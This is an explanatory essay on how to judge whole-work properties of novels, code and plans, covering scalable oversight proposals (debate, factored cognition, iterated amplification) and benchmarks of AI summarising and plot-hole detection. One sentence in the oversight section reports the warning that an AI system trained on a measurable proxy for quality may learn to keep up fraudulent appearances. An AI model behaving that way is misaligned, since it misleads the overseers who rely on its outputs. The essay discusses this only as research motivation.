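# Judging the overall quality of novels, codebases and plans

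## Why checking the parts can miss a property of the whole

Some qualities of a long work are global properties, meaning they can't be judged by examining its parts one at a time. Whether a novel's ending satisfies depends on what the earlier chapters set up. Whether a program will be easy to change depends on how its files rely on one another. A travel plan can include a good hotel, train and museum and still fail because the museum closes an hour before the train arrives.

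Editors, engineers and auditors have always judged overall quality, and where they could, they did so by taking in the whole work. This becomes impossible when the work is large enough. No one can hold a program of several million lines in mind, and a reader who finishes a long novel has forgotten most of its sentences. So people divide the labour. One editor checks chapter 12, one programmer reviews one change to the code, and one accountant checks one department's invoices. Each of these is a local check, in which someone examines one part of a work with little or no sight of the rest.

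Local checks find misspelt words, broken functions and wrong sums, and many people can do them at the same time. They tend to miss problems between the parts. An interface is the point where two parts of a system meet, including the assumptions each makes about the other. Coupling is the degree to which a choice in one part changes what is right in another. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do office tasks, illustrates both. An agent reviewing a company's software subscriptions cancels a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses. Anyone who checked only the cancellation would approve it, because it closes the budget gap, but it silently breaks an integration that another tool the company is keeping depends on.

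Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of why this happens. Simon defines a complex system as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", a definition quoted in the blog post *Complex systems* (2011). The whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows every part and every law of interaction still has to do a lot of work to find out how the whole behaves. Simon called systems in which that work stays small "nearly decomposable". Interactions between their subsystems are "weak but not negligible", in the wording of *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on the essay. Local checks work well on such systems because the interactions are weak, but occasionally fail because they are not negligible.

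### Four kinds of global property

Global properties differ in how much of the work a judge must have in view at once.

The easiest properties of the whole to check are totals and limits, such as a trip that must cost less than £2,000 or a manuscript that must stay under 120,000 words. Every hotel bill may look reasonable while the trip is over budget, but a checker can catch this by going through the parts in any order and keeping a running total. For a forty-chapter book with at most 10,000 words a chapter, that total never passes 400,000 and fits in 19 bits. The people checking the parts need the right instructions, though. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a very long list. If each worker reports only the second-smallest number in one stretch of the list, the right answer may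 not be among the reports. Each worker has to report the two smallest, and the answer is then easy to find.

Relations between distant parts are harder to check. In chapter 3 of a novel the heroine has never left Norway, but in chapter 31 she remembers her school in Lisbon. Each chapter is fine on its own, and a judge can see the contradiction only with both passages in view, or with one in view and a good record of the other. Faults like this have a witness, which is a short piece of evidence that settles a claim about a long work. Two quoted sentences show that the novel contradicts itself, and someone who has never opened the book can check them in a minute. The claim that it never contradicts itself has no such short proof, because someone has to have checked the whole book.

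By a design, people usually mean many choices that interact. A program with twenty design decisions and two reasonable options for each has 190 pairs of decisions, which a patient reviewer could check, but 1,048,576 possible complete designs. Checking every pair can still miss a conflict. If three teams need the same test bench on a day with two slots, and each slot fits only one team, any two teams can get a slot but all three cannot. Sometimes a critic can point to specific evidence of a design problem, such as a change that ought to be simple but requires edits to fifteen files. But a common complaint is that a different design would have been better, and to support that, the critic more or less has to produce the different design.

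The last kind of property is an effect on someone who takes in the whole, such as suspense or the feeling that a twist was fair. If the chapters of a detective novel were shuffled, every sentence would survive, but the suspense would be lost because it depended on what the reader knew at each moment and was waiting to find out. Quotations can support an argument about whether an ending works, for example by showing that the clue was there in chapter 4, but they don't settle it. The effect happens in people who have read the book in order to the end, so the straightforward way to measure it is to ask them, though they may not agree.

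### A forty-chapter novel

The number of possible relations between parts grows much faster than the number of parts. A novel of 40 chapters has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of chapters and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. If two of the chapters contradict each other, 40 readers who each take one chapter will together read the whole book, but none of them will read both of those chapters.

Suppose a fault in a 40-chapter novel shows only when two particular chapters are compared. A reader who picks ten chapters at random has about a 5.8% chance of reading both, because ten chapters contain 45 of the book's 780 possible pairs. If the fault shows only when three particular chapters are compared, the chance of reading all three is about 1.2% (120 of 9,880 possible triples). For the two-chapter fault, reading half the book gives a 24% chance, and a reader needs 29 chapters for a better than even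 chance. These figures are upper limits on the chance of catching the fault, since a reader can read all the relevant chapters and still not notice it.

A team can do better by planning which chapters each reader gets. Suppose it divides the novel into eight blocks of five chapters and gives each reader two blocks. There are 28 ways to pick two blocks out of eight, so 28 readers cover every pair of chapters. That takes 280 chapter-readings, or seven readings of the entire novel. If each reader instead picked ten chapters at random, it would take 51 readers to reach a 95% chance of covering one given pair. Covering every triple by the same method takes 56 readers with three blocks each, which is 21 readings of the novel. Splitting the novel can therefore work for finding a contradiction, provided the organiser knows to assign pairs of blocks, but the amount of reading rises steeply with the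 number of chapters a fault involves.

The obvious remedy is to read in order and keep a running summary. This catches many problems. If the summary records who has died, who has married and who knows the secret, the reader of chapter 31 will notice when a dead man turns up at a party. The summary can also include any running total. But it leaves out whatever the summariser did not think worth keeping. Suppose each chapter establishes a hundred small facts and the summary has room for three hundred. By chapter 31, the earlier chapters have established 3,000 facts, and the summary holds a tenth of them. A good summariser keeps the important tenth, but after chapter 3 "she has never left Norway" may not look important, and it may be dropped before chapter 31 makes it matter.

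Better summarising does not solve this problem. Suppose the first half of a book settles *n* independent yes-or-no facts, and the second half may contradict any of them. Take two first halves that differ in at least one fact, and a second half that contradicts one of them and agrees with the other. If both first halves had the same summary, a reader with only that summary would give the same verdict in both cases, and one verdict would be wrong. So each of the 2ⁿ combinations of facts needs its own summary, which means the summary takes at least *n* bits, as many as a plain list of the facts. A shorter summary works only if the summariser correctly guesses which facts will not matter.

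*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compared two versions of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The plain model reads everything in one pass, while the other version summarises what it has read whenever its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) fills up. On questions that needed a few documents out of a thousand, the summarising version got 70.5% right and the plain model got none, because the documents did not fit in its context window. When the answer depended on nearly every line of a text, the summarising version scored 46 out of 100 and the plain model scored 44. When it depended on nearly every pair of entries, both scored 0.1.

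That last result is not really evidence against summaries, because the texts in the pairs test ran to only 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and GPT-5's window holds 272,000. The plain model could see the whole text, and the summarising version had little reason to summarise. Spotting a clash requires having both passages in view and also comparing them. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which scored 76 on the same test, keeps the full text outside the model. The model writes code that runs copies of the model on chosen slices of the text, in loops if needed. The test had only 20 pair questions, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than their exact scores.

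### Splitting as a way to supervise AI

This matters to AI safety because developers often train AI systems by having people judge their output, which fails when people cannot judge it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave the example of managing a large computer network's security. They warned that if developers instead reward a measurable stand-in for quality, a system trained hard on it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. One such method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue, and a person decides which gave the more true and useful information.

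Another is factored cognition, the proposal to solve or judge hard tasks by splitting them into small, mostly independent subtasks. Paul Christiano's blog post *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, describes an early form. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano said he did not know how capable practical versions of this would be. A commenter asked what the hardest solvable problem would be if each person had one day and ten questions to pass down, with ten levels in total, which makes a tree of about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, though "most people aren't so optimistic". The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

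Ought, a non-profit research group, took up the idea and named it factored cognition. The project page, Ought's *Factored Cognition*, describes a thought experiment in which the reader has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 assistants, each a fast copy of the reader with 15 minutes and 100 assistants of their own. A talk from the same project, Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), explains how this could handle a whole book. A novel is too long to paste into a question, so workers pass around pointers, references that let the next worker open only the part they need. The talk also notes that such a tree of workers can run any algorithm. It would fail on a problem only because people with 15 minutes each could not come up with the right algorithm between them.

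Ought posed it as an open question whether factored cognition can handle any task, or in the words of the talk, "essentially all important tasks". In later notes on the talk, the speaker stressed that factored cognition is a research question and would not be a way of aligning AI by itself. The speaker's example of an especially hard problem is a puzzle halfway through a mathematics textbook, which an ordinary reader solves with concepts built up over weeks.

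In iterated amplification, a method proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a question, copies of an AI system answer the pieces, the person combines the answers, and the system trains on the result. The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program doing the splitting. The method worked, but they said the tests shed no light on whether people can split interesting real tasks.

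Large works are a hard test of the assumption because the interactions between parts must become subtasks too. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two sets of attacks might interact. Two components need only one such extra subtask, but forty components, such as the chapters of a novel, have 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, and someone must know which ones are worth checking. It is also unclear what subtask would assess suspense, since the scheme works by ensuring that no worker reads the whole book.

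### The case for splitting

There is still a strong case for dividing work among many contributors. People already build things that no one person understands. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) mention skyscrapers, aeroplanes and the iPhone, and estimate that about a billion people contribute to the iPhone. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of an AI system should be easier to organise than people, with no office politics. The arrangement also need not be efficient, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one still provide something to learn from.

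Splitting work into parts also limits the damage an error can do. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One must start again from scratch after every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. If the chance of a call is 1% at each part, the first finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, and the second finishes a subassembly in about nine attempts out of ten.

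Meyerson and colleagues used voting to get language models through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, without a single error. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves should go wrong after about a hundred. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead. If there is only one wrong answer and the model gives the right one with probability *p*, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99%.

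The puzzle is unusually easy to split into steps, though. Each move depends only on the current position of the disks and a little information about the last move, so a very short record contains everything the next step needs. The researchers also assumed the division into steps was given in advance, leaving open how to find a good one.

Xu and colleagues studied a case closer to judging a long text. They cut texts of 128,000 tokens into pieces, gave each to a worker model and had another model merge the reports. This did as well as or better than the strongest single pass on five of six tasks, including summarising and answering questions, because models get worse at long inputs faster than merging loses information. The exception was working out which character's name was missing from a script's dialogue. They separate the losses into workers' mistakes, bad merging, and a remainder that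 would persist even if every worker did perfectly and the best available merger combined the reports. On the dialogue task, most of the loss was of this third kind. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that Zhang and colleagues' splitting method often did worse than a single pass on texts under 131,000 tokens, which already fit in the model's window.

Simon illustrated the difference with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying its 10²⁰ combinations one by one is hopeless, but if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs about 500 tries. Totals and solved puzzles are like the faulty safe because each addition or move can be checked separately. In a novel, checking chapter 3 alone can't show whether it sets up what chapter 31 will need.

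Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". Their scheme allows for this because it splits problems only to produce training answers, and the finished system may learn to solve a problem as a whole. But those answers are still assembled from pieces, so if they don't distinguish good endings from bad ones, training on them won't teach the system the difference.

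## Summarising a whole book from summaries of its passages

Three years after Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on toy problems, Christiano and others at OpenAI tried a simpler version on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, then the company's main language model, to summarise passages of a book and then summarise the summaries. Splitting the task solved two problems. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at once. Its human supervisors also needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than fifty times as long as one piece of the split task took them.

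### How the tree works

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. An average book yields about 200 passages, and GPT-3 summarises each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and GPT-3 summarises each batch, which leaves about 20 summaries. GPT-3 keeps summarising the results in batches of up to eight until there is a single summary of at most 384 tokens (under 300 words). A typical book takes four rounds of summarising.

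When GPT-3 summarises a passage, its input also includes summaries of the passages just before it, as many as fit in its context window. About ten fit if they are full length. So the input for passage 150 includes summaries of passages 140 to 149, but the input for passage 10 includes nothing about passage 150.

People gave feedback on one summarising task at a time. Paid labellers first wrote summaries of passages, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those summaries. The labellers then compared pairs of GPT-3's own summaries, and the researchers trained the model to produce the kind that labellers picked. Reading a passage took a labeller about two and a half minutes, and each comparison took another minute and a half. The researchers began with passages from the openings of books and moved on to summarising the summaries once the lower-level ones looked reasonable.

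At the higher levels, labellers judged how well each new summary condensed the joined summaries below it, without checking the book. If a lower summary had the wrong character dying, a higher summary that faithfully repeated the mistake deserved a good mark. Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to judge each summary against the book's text, using the lower summaries as an aid, but GPT-3's context window was too small to give the model the same access.

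### What people who had read the books thought

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 12 hours a book, the reading took about 960 hours in total. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

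The best model got a 6 for a little over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. On average its summaries were still far worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than its work on any single step of the tree, so judging by the step scores alone would have overrated the full summaries.

In the novel *In an Instant*, the narrator, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over her family and her best friend Mo as a ghost. One GPT-3 summary said that Mo died in the crash rather than Finn, and described Finn's brother as the brother of her sister's boyfriend. Labellers gave this summary a 2 and the best human summary a 6.3. They named mix-ups between characters as the most frequent and serious problem. GPT-3 also missed the point of some books, and once summarised Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* without mentioning his presidency.

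### Which failures come from splitting

Some failures would remain even if the model made no mistakes. Wu and colleagues mention details that only turn out to matter later, as in a mystery. A summary can leave these out, just as it can leave out the fact that the heroine had never left Norway. Wu and colleagues also describe small signs of love or resentment spread over a whole book, which together form a major theme but are each too minor for a chapter summary.

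But these losses depend on the summariser not being told what to look for. In a small trial, the researchers ran the tree again with a question about the book added at every step. They judged that the result answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, against 10 for ordinary summaries. The book was still in pieces and the model was the same, so the gain came from adding the question. However, somebody has to think of each question, and each one needs a new pass through the entire book.

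The mistake about *Pride and Prejudice* has a different cause. In one passage someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. GPT-3 saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues rightly treat this as a weakness of splitting, but a less rigid way of cutting would probably have prevented it, since the answer was in the same chapter. The summaries also changed noticeably when the researchers moved the cutting points at random. *Storyline Trees* (2026) describes a system that instead cuts novels into scenes and groups them by plotline and theme.

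Errors that compound up the tree come partly from the model and partly from the design. A better model makes fewer mistakes at the bottom, but in this tree nobody above the bottom level could check the book to correct the rest. This can be fixed while still splitting the book into passages. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries generally become more faithful when the model also gets relevant source passages while it merges.

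Some of the problems may have had little to do with splitting the books into passages. The summaries often read like lists of events, and Wu and colleagues thought more training at the top of the tree might help. But the last large model they trained on all levels was worse than the previous one, and they could neither explain why nor rule out a bug. Genre also mattered, as the six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh in the ratings of model summaries. This may be because non-fiction chapters depend less on each other, which would make those books closer to Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

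### A tree or a running summary

The main alternative to a tree is a running summary. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 100 newly published books, averaging 190,000 tokens. Four annotators read summaries by GPT-4 and marked every place that confused them. They marked 840 places in the running summaries and 353 in the tree summaries. Most were omissions, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies.

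The researchers then had GPT-4 mark the confusing sentences, and annotators judged 78% of its complaints reasonable, compared with 80% of human ones. A summary's score is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 found nothing confusing.

| Model and size of each piece | Tree | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2,048 tokens | 84.2 | 67.0 |
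| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The bottom row suggests that running summaries did badly because they had to be revised so many times. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, a model has to revise its summary more than 90 times to get through an average book, adding some details and dropping others each time. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, which fit in the unusually large window of Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2, it needs only three revisions. Chang and colleagues think the tree does better on small pieces because merging is an easier instruction to follow than updating.

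The annotators preferred the tree summaries overall by 54% to 44%, a smaller gap than in the scores. They preferred the running summaries for detail by 83% to 11%, and some were willing to put up with confusion to get more of the story.

These scores measure whether a summary makes sense to someone who has not read the book, so a wrong or badly incomplete summary can still score well. Chang and colleagues examined summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Claude 2, working on the large pieces, left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end, yet the same setting scores over 90 in the table.

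### Reading the whole book at once

By 2024 several models could take in a whole novel, so splitting books was no longer technically necessary. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these models could also use what they took in. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote the pairs, each made up of a true claim and a slightly altered false version. The model gets the full book and one claim at a time, and gets a point for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

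Testing on recent books matters because models memorise famous ones. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3 could match the best systems of the day on questions about well-known books and film scripts without seeing any of the text. When they renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, their summariser still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort.

The NoCha website gives an example pair of claims, one true and one false, about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens. The reader who wrote it explains that the "key" is really the cure for a poison, so there is no portal to find. When Karpinska and colleagues gave the pair to one model, it rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from Rona's chest. When given the false claim, it did not dispute that the key came from there.

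The best model of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right. Second readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%, but that is a score on single claims. If their errors were independent, it would come to about 95% of pairs. The models did worst where the evidence was most spread out:

- When one or two sentences settled the matter, the leading commercial models averaged 59.8%.
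- When it took a longer passage, they averaged 47.6%.
- When it took reasoning over the whole book, they averaged 41.6%. Nearly half of the pairs that the researchers classified were of this kind.

Extra text also lowered accuracy. Karpinska and colleagues asked models about single stories from four short-story collections, giving them either the one story or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. Selecting excerpts did not fully solve the problem either. When a keyword search picked the 50 most relevant excerpts, about 17% of an average book, GPT-4o got 49.7% of pairs right. In a sample sorted by how much text was needed, it got 73.3% right where a sentence or two was enough and 41.4% on claims about the whole book.

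*CLIPPER* (2025) gives another reason not to treat summaries as a substitute for the book. It trained small models on true and false claims that other models had written from book outlines. Training helped a great deal, but the models did worse on NoCha than on the outline-based claims, probably because human readers wrote NoCha's claims and often focused on details that outlines leave out.

All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current one can do. A long novel can now fit in a model's context window. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens and the window of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol at 1.05 million. According to *SCOUT* (2026), leading models now find a single planted sentence in a long text almost every time, but still have trouble combining evidence from many places.

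The newer experiments suggest that reading everything removes some of the old failures and changes where others occur. A model that can see the whole chapter should not mistake a dance for a marriage, but it still has to decide what is important and work out which distant passages are related.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a novel models include in their summaries. Nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised 150 out-of-copyright novels, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from the title and author alone. Another model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. On a scale from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at the end, the average sentence fell at 0.54 in Wikipedia plot summaries, 0.53 in the models' summaries without the text and 0.57 with it. The shift from Wikipedia to the models with the text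 is small, about one chapter in a novel of average length (32 chapters), and Wikipedia's editors don't define what a good summary is. But it is in the opposite direction from GPT-3's tree, which labellers said dwelt too much on early material. GPT 5.4 also covered more of the chapters than the human summaries did, so having the full text helped with completeness.

Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), who work at the audio-fiction company Pocket FM, make a sharper comparison in *Narrative World Model*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write questions about five serial novels, and kept 176 that each needed evidence from at least two chapters. In chapter 1 of one novel, for example, the heroine's childhood obesity is put down to a mistaken prescription, but in chapter 11 a villain confesses to having caused it on purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly when it got only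 the chapters with the evidence. When it got every chapter up to that point in the story, typically about 80,000 tokens, it answered 85.2% correctly and missed 26, even though the text included the same evidence and fit well within its context window.

Opus 4.8 had also vetted the questions, so its perfect score overstates how well it did. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175 of the 176 questions correctly from the same chapters. The company's own system for picking out relevant material scored 89.8% with about a seventh of the text, and the difference between that score and the score from reading everything is small enough that it could be due to chance.

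Belcak and colleagues argue that models don't need long inputs at all. They stored each long text in files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol search the files and read parts of them, condensing their notes when these grew too long. On seven tests with long inputs, Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher this way than when it got the whole input at once. GPT 5.6 Sol scored higher on every test, by 1 to 31 points. The models rarely had to condense anything, which suggests that most of the questions depended on only a small part of the text.

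This is good evidence that a model can answer questions about a book without holding all of it in view. It is much weaker evidence that a model can judge the book that way, because every one of those tests starts with a question, which the model can use to decide where to look. A model asked which hotel the characters stay at in Paris can search for hotels, but it has no search term for whether the ending is earned, and may only learn which early scenes matter by reading to the end. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from long inputs.

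Longer windows also don't help people check the summaries. A model can now read a novel in one go, but a person still needs the 12 hours to read it. The human check in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* covered the summaries of just one book, because hiring several people to read more would have cost too much. The paper cites earlier work in which checking the summaries of one book took 10 hours and cost $200 to $250, on top of the reading. AI judges are cheaper, but *LongNovel* (2026) tested openly available models on finding false statements in summaries of novels and concluded that they are not yet good enough. The largest had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so stronger models may well do better.

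## Finding plot holes and continuity errors in long fiction

Someone checking a novel for plot holes knows what kind of fault to look for, but not where it is or which facts it involves. That makes the task harder than answering a question about the book, and probably easier than judging whether the book is good.

The most general kind of plot hole is the continuity error, a statement that contradicts what the story has already established. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines it formally. If *F* is the set of all statements that are true in a story, a statement *φ* in *F* is a continuity error when the rest of *F* implies that *φ* is false, or in symbols *F* ∖ {*φ*} ⟹ ¬*φ*.

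Checking a claim for continuity errors involves the whole story, because the statements that contradict it can be anywhere and there can be any number of them. For example, one chapter of a novel might say that a ferry crossing takes six hours, another that the ferry leaves at noon, and a third that the passengers are ashore by three that afternoon. These statements conflict only when all three are taken together.

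Taken literally, the definition would make every statement in a story an error once the story contained a single contradiction, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply everything. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge this problem but set it aside, since readers easily follow the Sherlock Holmes stories even though Watson's war wound is in his arm in one story and his leg in another.

Some plot holes also depend on assumptions that stories leave unstated. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to work out what his last word meant. This is a plot hole only if the viewer assumes that nobody hears the last word of a man who dies alone. So the full definition lets the reader's ordinary beliefs count as premises, unless the story gives a reason to drop them.

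### Planting errors in short stories

Models may have read about famous plot holes during training, so Sclar and colleagues made new ones. A language model divided a short story into three acts and listed the facts that act one establishes. It also scored how much each fact mattered later, and the researchers kept those with middling scores, because reversing a trivial fact changes nothing and reversing a central one produces nonsense. A model then rewrote the whole story with one fact reversed. A program joined the original act one to the rewritten acts two and three, so that the later acts would contradict the first.

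In one result, a traveller eats at a strange house, and the girls who fed him leave. He "did not see them again", but in the next paragraph they follow him out of the door looking worried.

The rewriting often failed to produce a real contradiction, so the stories went through two filters. First, a model looked at the changed lines and had to find an error in at least four of five attempts. Then at least three people read each story, and a majority had to agree that it contained an error. Of the roughly 300 stories people read, 207 passed. The researchers added 207 untouched originals, and the average story in the finished set was 731 words long.

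A checker had to decide whether each story contained an error, so guessing scores 50%. For comparison, nine English undergraduates judged 50 stories, with three answers collected per story and about 15 minutes allowed for each. The researchers also made a second set of 200 longer stories but did not test people on it.

| Checker | Flawed stories caught | Alarms that were right | Accuracy | Accuracy on longer stories |
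|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 84% | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 73% | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check of each complaint | 63% | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 42% | 96% | 70% | 61% |
| Sentence-pair detector | 100% | 52% | 53% | 48% |

A checker can flag a flawed story for the wrong reason, so a stricter score also required it to point to the right sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 and people scored 0.68. A checker that always answered "no error" would score 0.50, so these results are less impressive than they sound.

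### Why comparing sentences in pairs fails

The sentence-pair detector is a small model trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another. It compared every sentence in a story with every other and flagged the story if any pair seemed to clash. It caught all the flawed stories, but only because it flagged nearly every story, including more than 90% of the sound ones. It got 0.04 on the stricter score.

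Part of the reason is the number of comparisons. If a 731-word story has 40 sentences, there are 1,560 ordered pairs. A detector that wrongly flagged one pair in 500 would raise a false alarm on about 96% of consistent stories of that length, assuming its mistakes were independent. This detector is right 91% of the time on a standard test of sentence pairs, which is far too low.

A better detector would still lack the context needed to confirm a contradiction. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test with three conditions: the story must establish a fact, then make a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time, and contain nothing that reconciles the two, such as an event that changes the fact. Two sentences can meet the first two conditions, but checking the third requires the surrounding story.

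In one tale from Sclar and colleagues' set, a dog called Kulloo is killed and buried by his master, then later walks into a courtroom and testifies. On their own, these events contradict each other, but Kulloo has been able to talk from the start, and before dying he foretold that he would save his master again.

Two contradictory quotations prove a plot hole only if nothing elsewhere in the book reconciles them. Sometimes the author intended the contradiction. In the serial novel where the heroine's childhood obesity is blamed on a mistaken prescription, the villain's confession contradicts chapter 1 as a plot twist. But a defender of the book can also answer a false accusation briefly, by quoting the passage that resolves the contradiction. This is part of the appeal of debate as a way of checking such claims.

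### Missed errors and invented ones

People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. People raised few false alarms but missed over a third of the flawed stories, which Sclar and colleagues attributed to overlooked details and limited working memory. For example, a reader who has forgotten that the girls left for good won't notice that their return is a contradiction.

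Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more, but it also reported errors that were not there. Many of these came from misreading a character's intentions. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house. A year later a troll asks Halvor whether the big cat (the bear) is still there, and Halvor claims that she is at home with seven kittens. The model flagged this as an error because the bear belonged to the traveller, apparently missing that Halvor was bluffing. GPT-4o made a similar mistake about a merchant who promises a poor woman food in exchange for a pearl and does not deliver. It flagged the merchant's character as inconsistent, when he had lied to her.

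Models also reported nonexistent plot holes when they misread the timeline or who was alive, or did not account for the genre. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged Kulloo's return as an error because his story had not established any magic that would explain it.

Asking a second copy of the model to confirm each complaint mostly replaced false alarms with missed errors. The share of alarms that were right rose from 73% to 81%, but the share of flawed stories caught fell from 83% to 63%, about the same as for people. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its accuracy from 71% to 69%, while extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66% to 73%. Reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and stuck to it.

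Half of the stories in this test had errors, so every checker in the table looks more useful than it would be on ordinary fiction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged about 31% of the stories without errors. If only one story in ten had an error, about three-quarters of the stories it flagged would be false alarms, as would over 60% of those flagged by people.

Some of the apparent false alarms were correct, however. The researchers showed people the errors that models had reported in the unaltered stories, and a majority agreed with 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37 reports. The researchers removed those stories before calculating the final scores. Researchers know which errors they planted in a story, but not how many it already had.

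The longer stories ran from 1,200 to 4,000 words and averaged 2,703. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%, and the best model, o1, reached 61%. On the stricter score, o1 got 0.53, compared with 0.51 for always answering "no error". A story 3.7 times as long has about 14 times as many pairs of sentences, so some decline is expected, but 4,000 words is only about the length of a chapter. Both models came out in 2024, and later ones are much better at finding at least the obvious contradictions.

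Summaries can also introduce plot holes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the second check, reported errors in 31% of 200 fairy tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon goes straight from sleeping to chasing. Anyone checking the tale from that summary would mistake the omission for a plot hole in the original.

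### Counting errors in stories that models write

Models now write long fiction as well as reading it, and researchers need to know how often it contradicts itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a test called ConStory-Bench, which asks models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words each. It sorts errors into 19 types in five groups:

- timeline and plot, such as journeys that take impossible times or plot threads that the story abandons
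- character, such as someone failing to recognise an old friend
- the rules and geography of the story's world
- factual details, such as green eyes that turn brown
- style, such as a switch from "I" to "she" in the middle of a scene

OpenAI's o4-mini counts the errors, acting as an AI judge (a language model that scores or criticises a work). For each group of errors, it picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and records the conflicting quotations with their positions. A story's score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

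OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score, 0.113, where lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, and the worst model scored 3.66. Contradictions about geography came on average 31% of the story's length after the facts they contradicted, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The gap was under 5% for switches in point of view, so an editor reading one scene at a time would catch most of those switches but miss many of the contradictions about geography.

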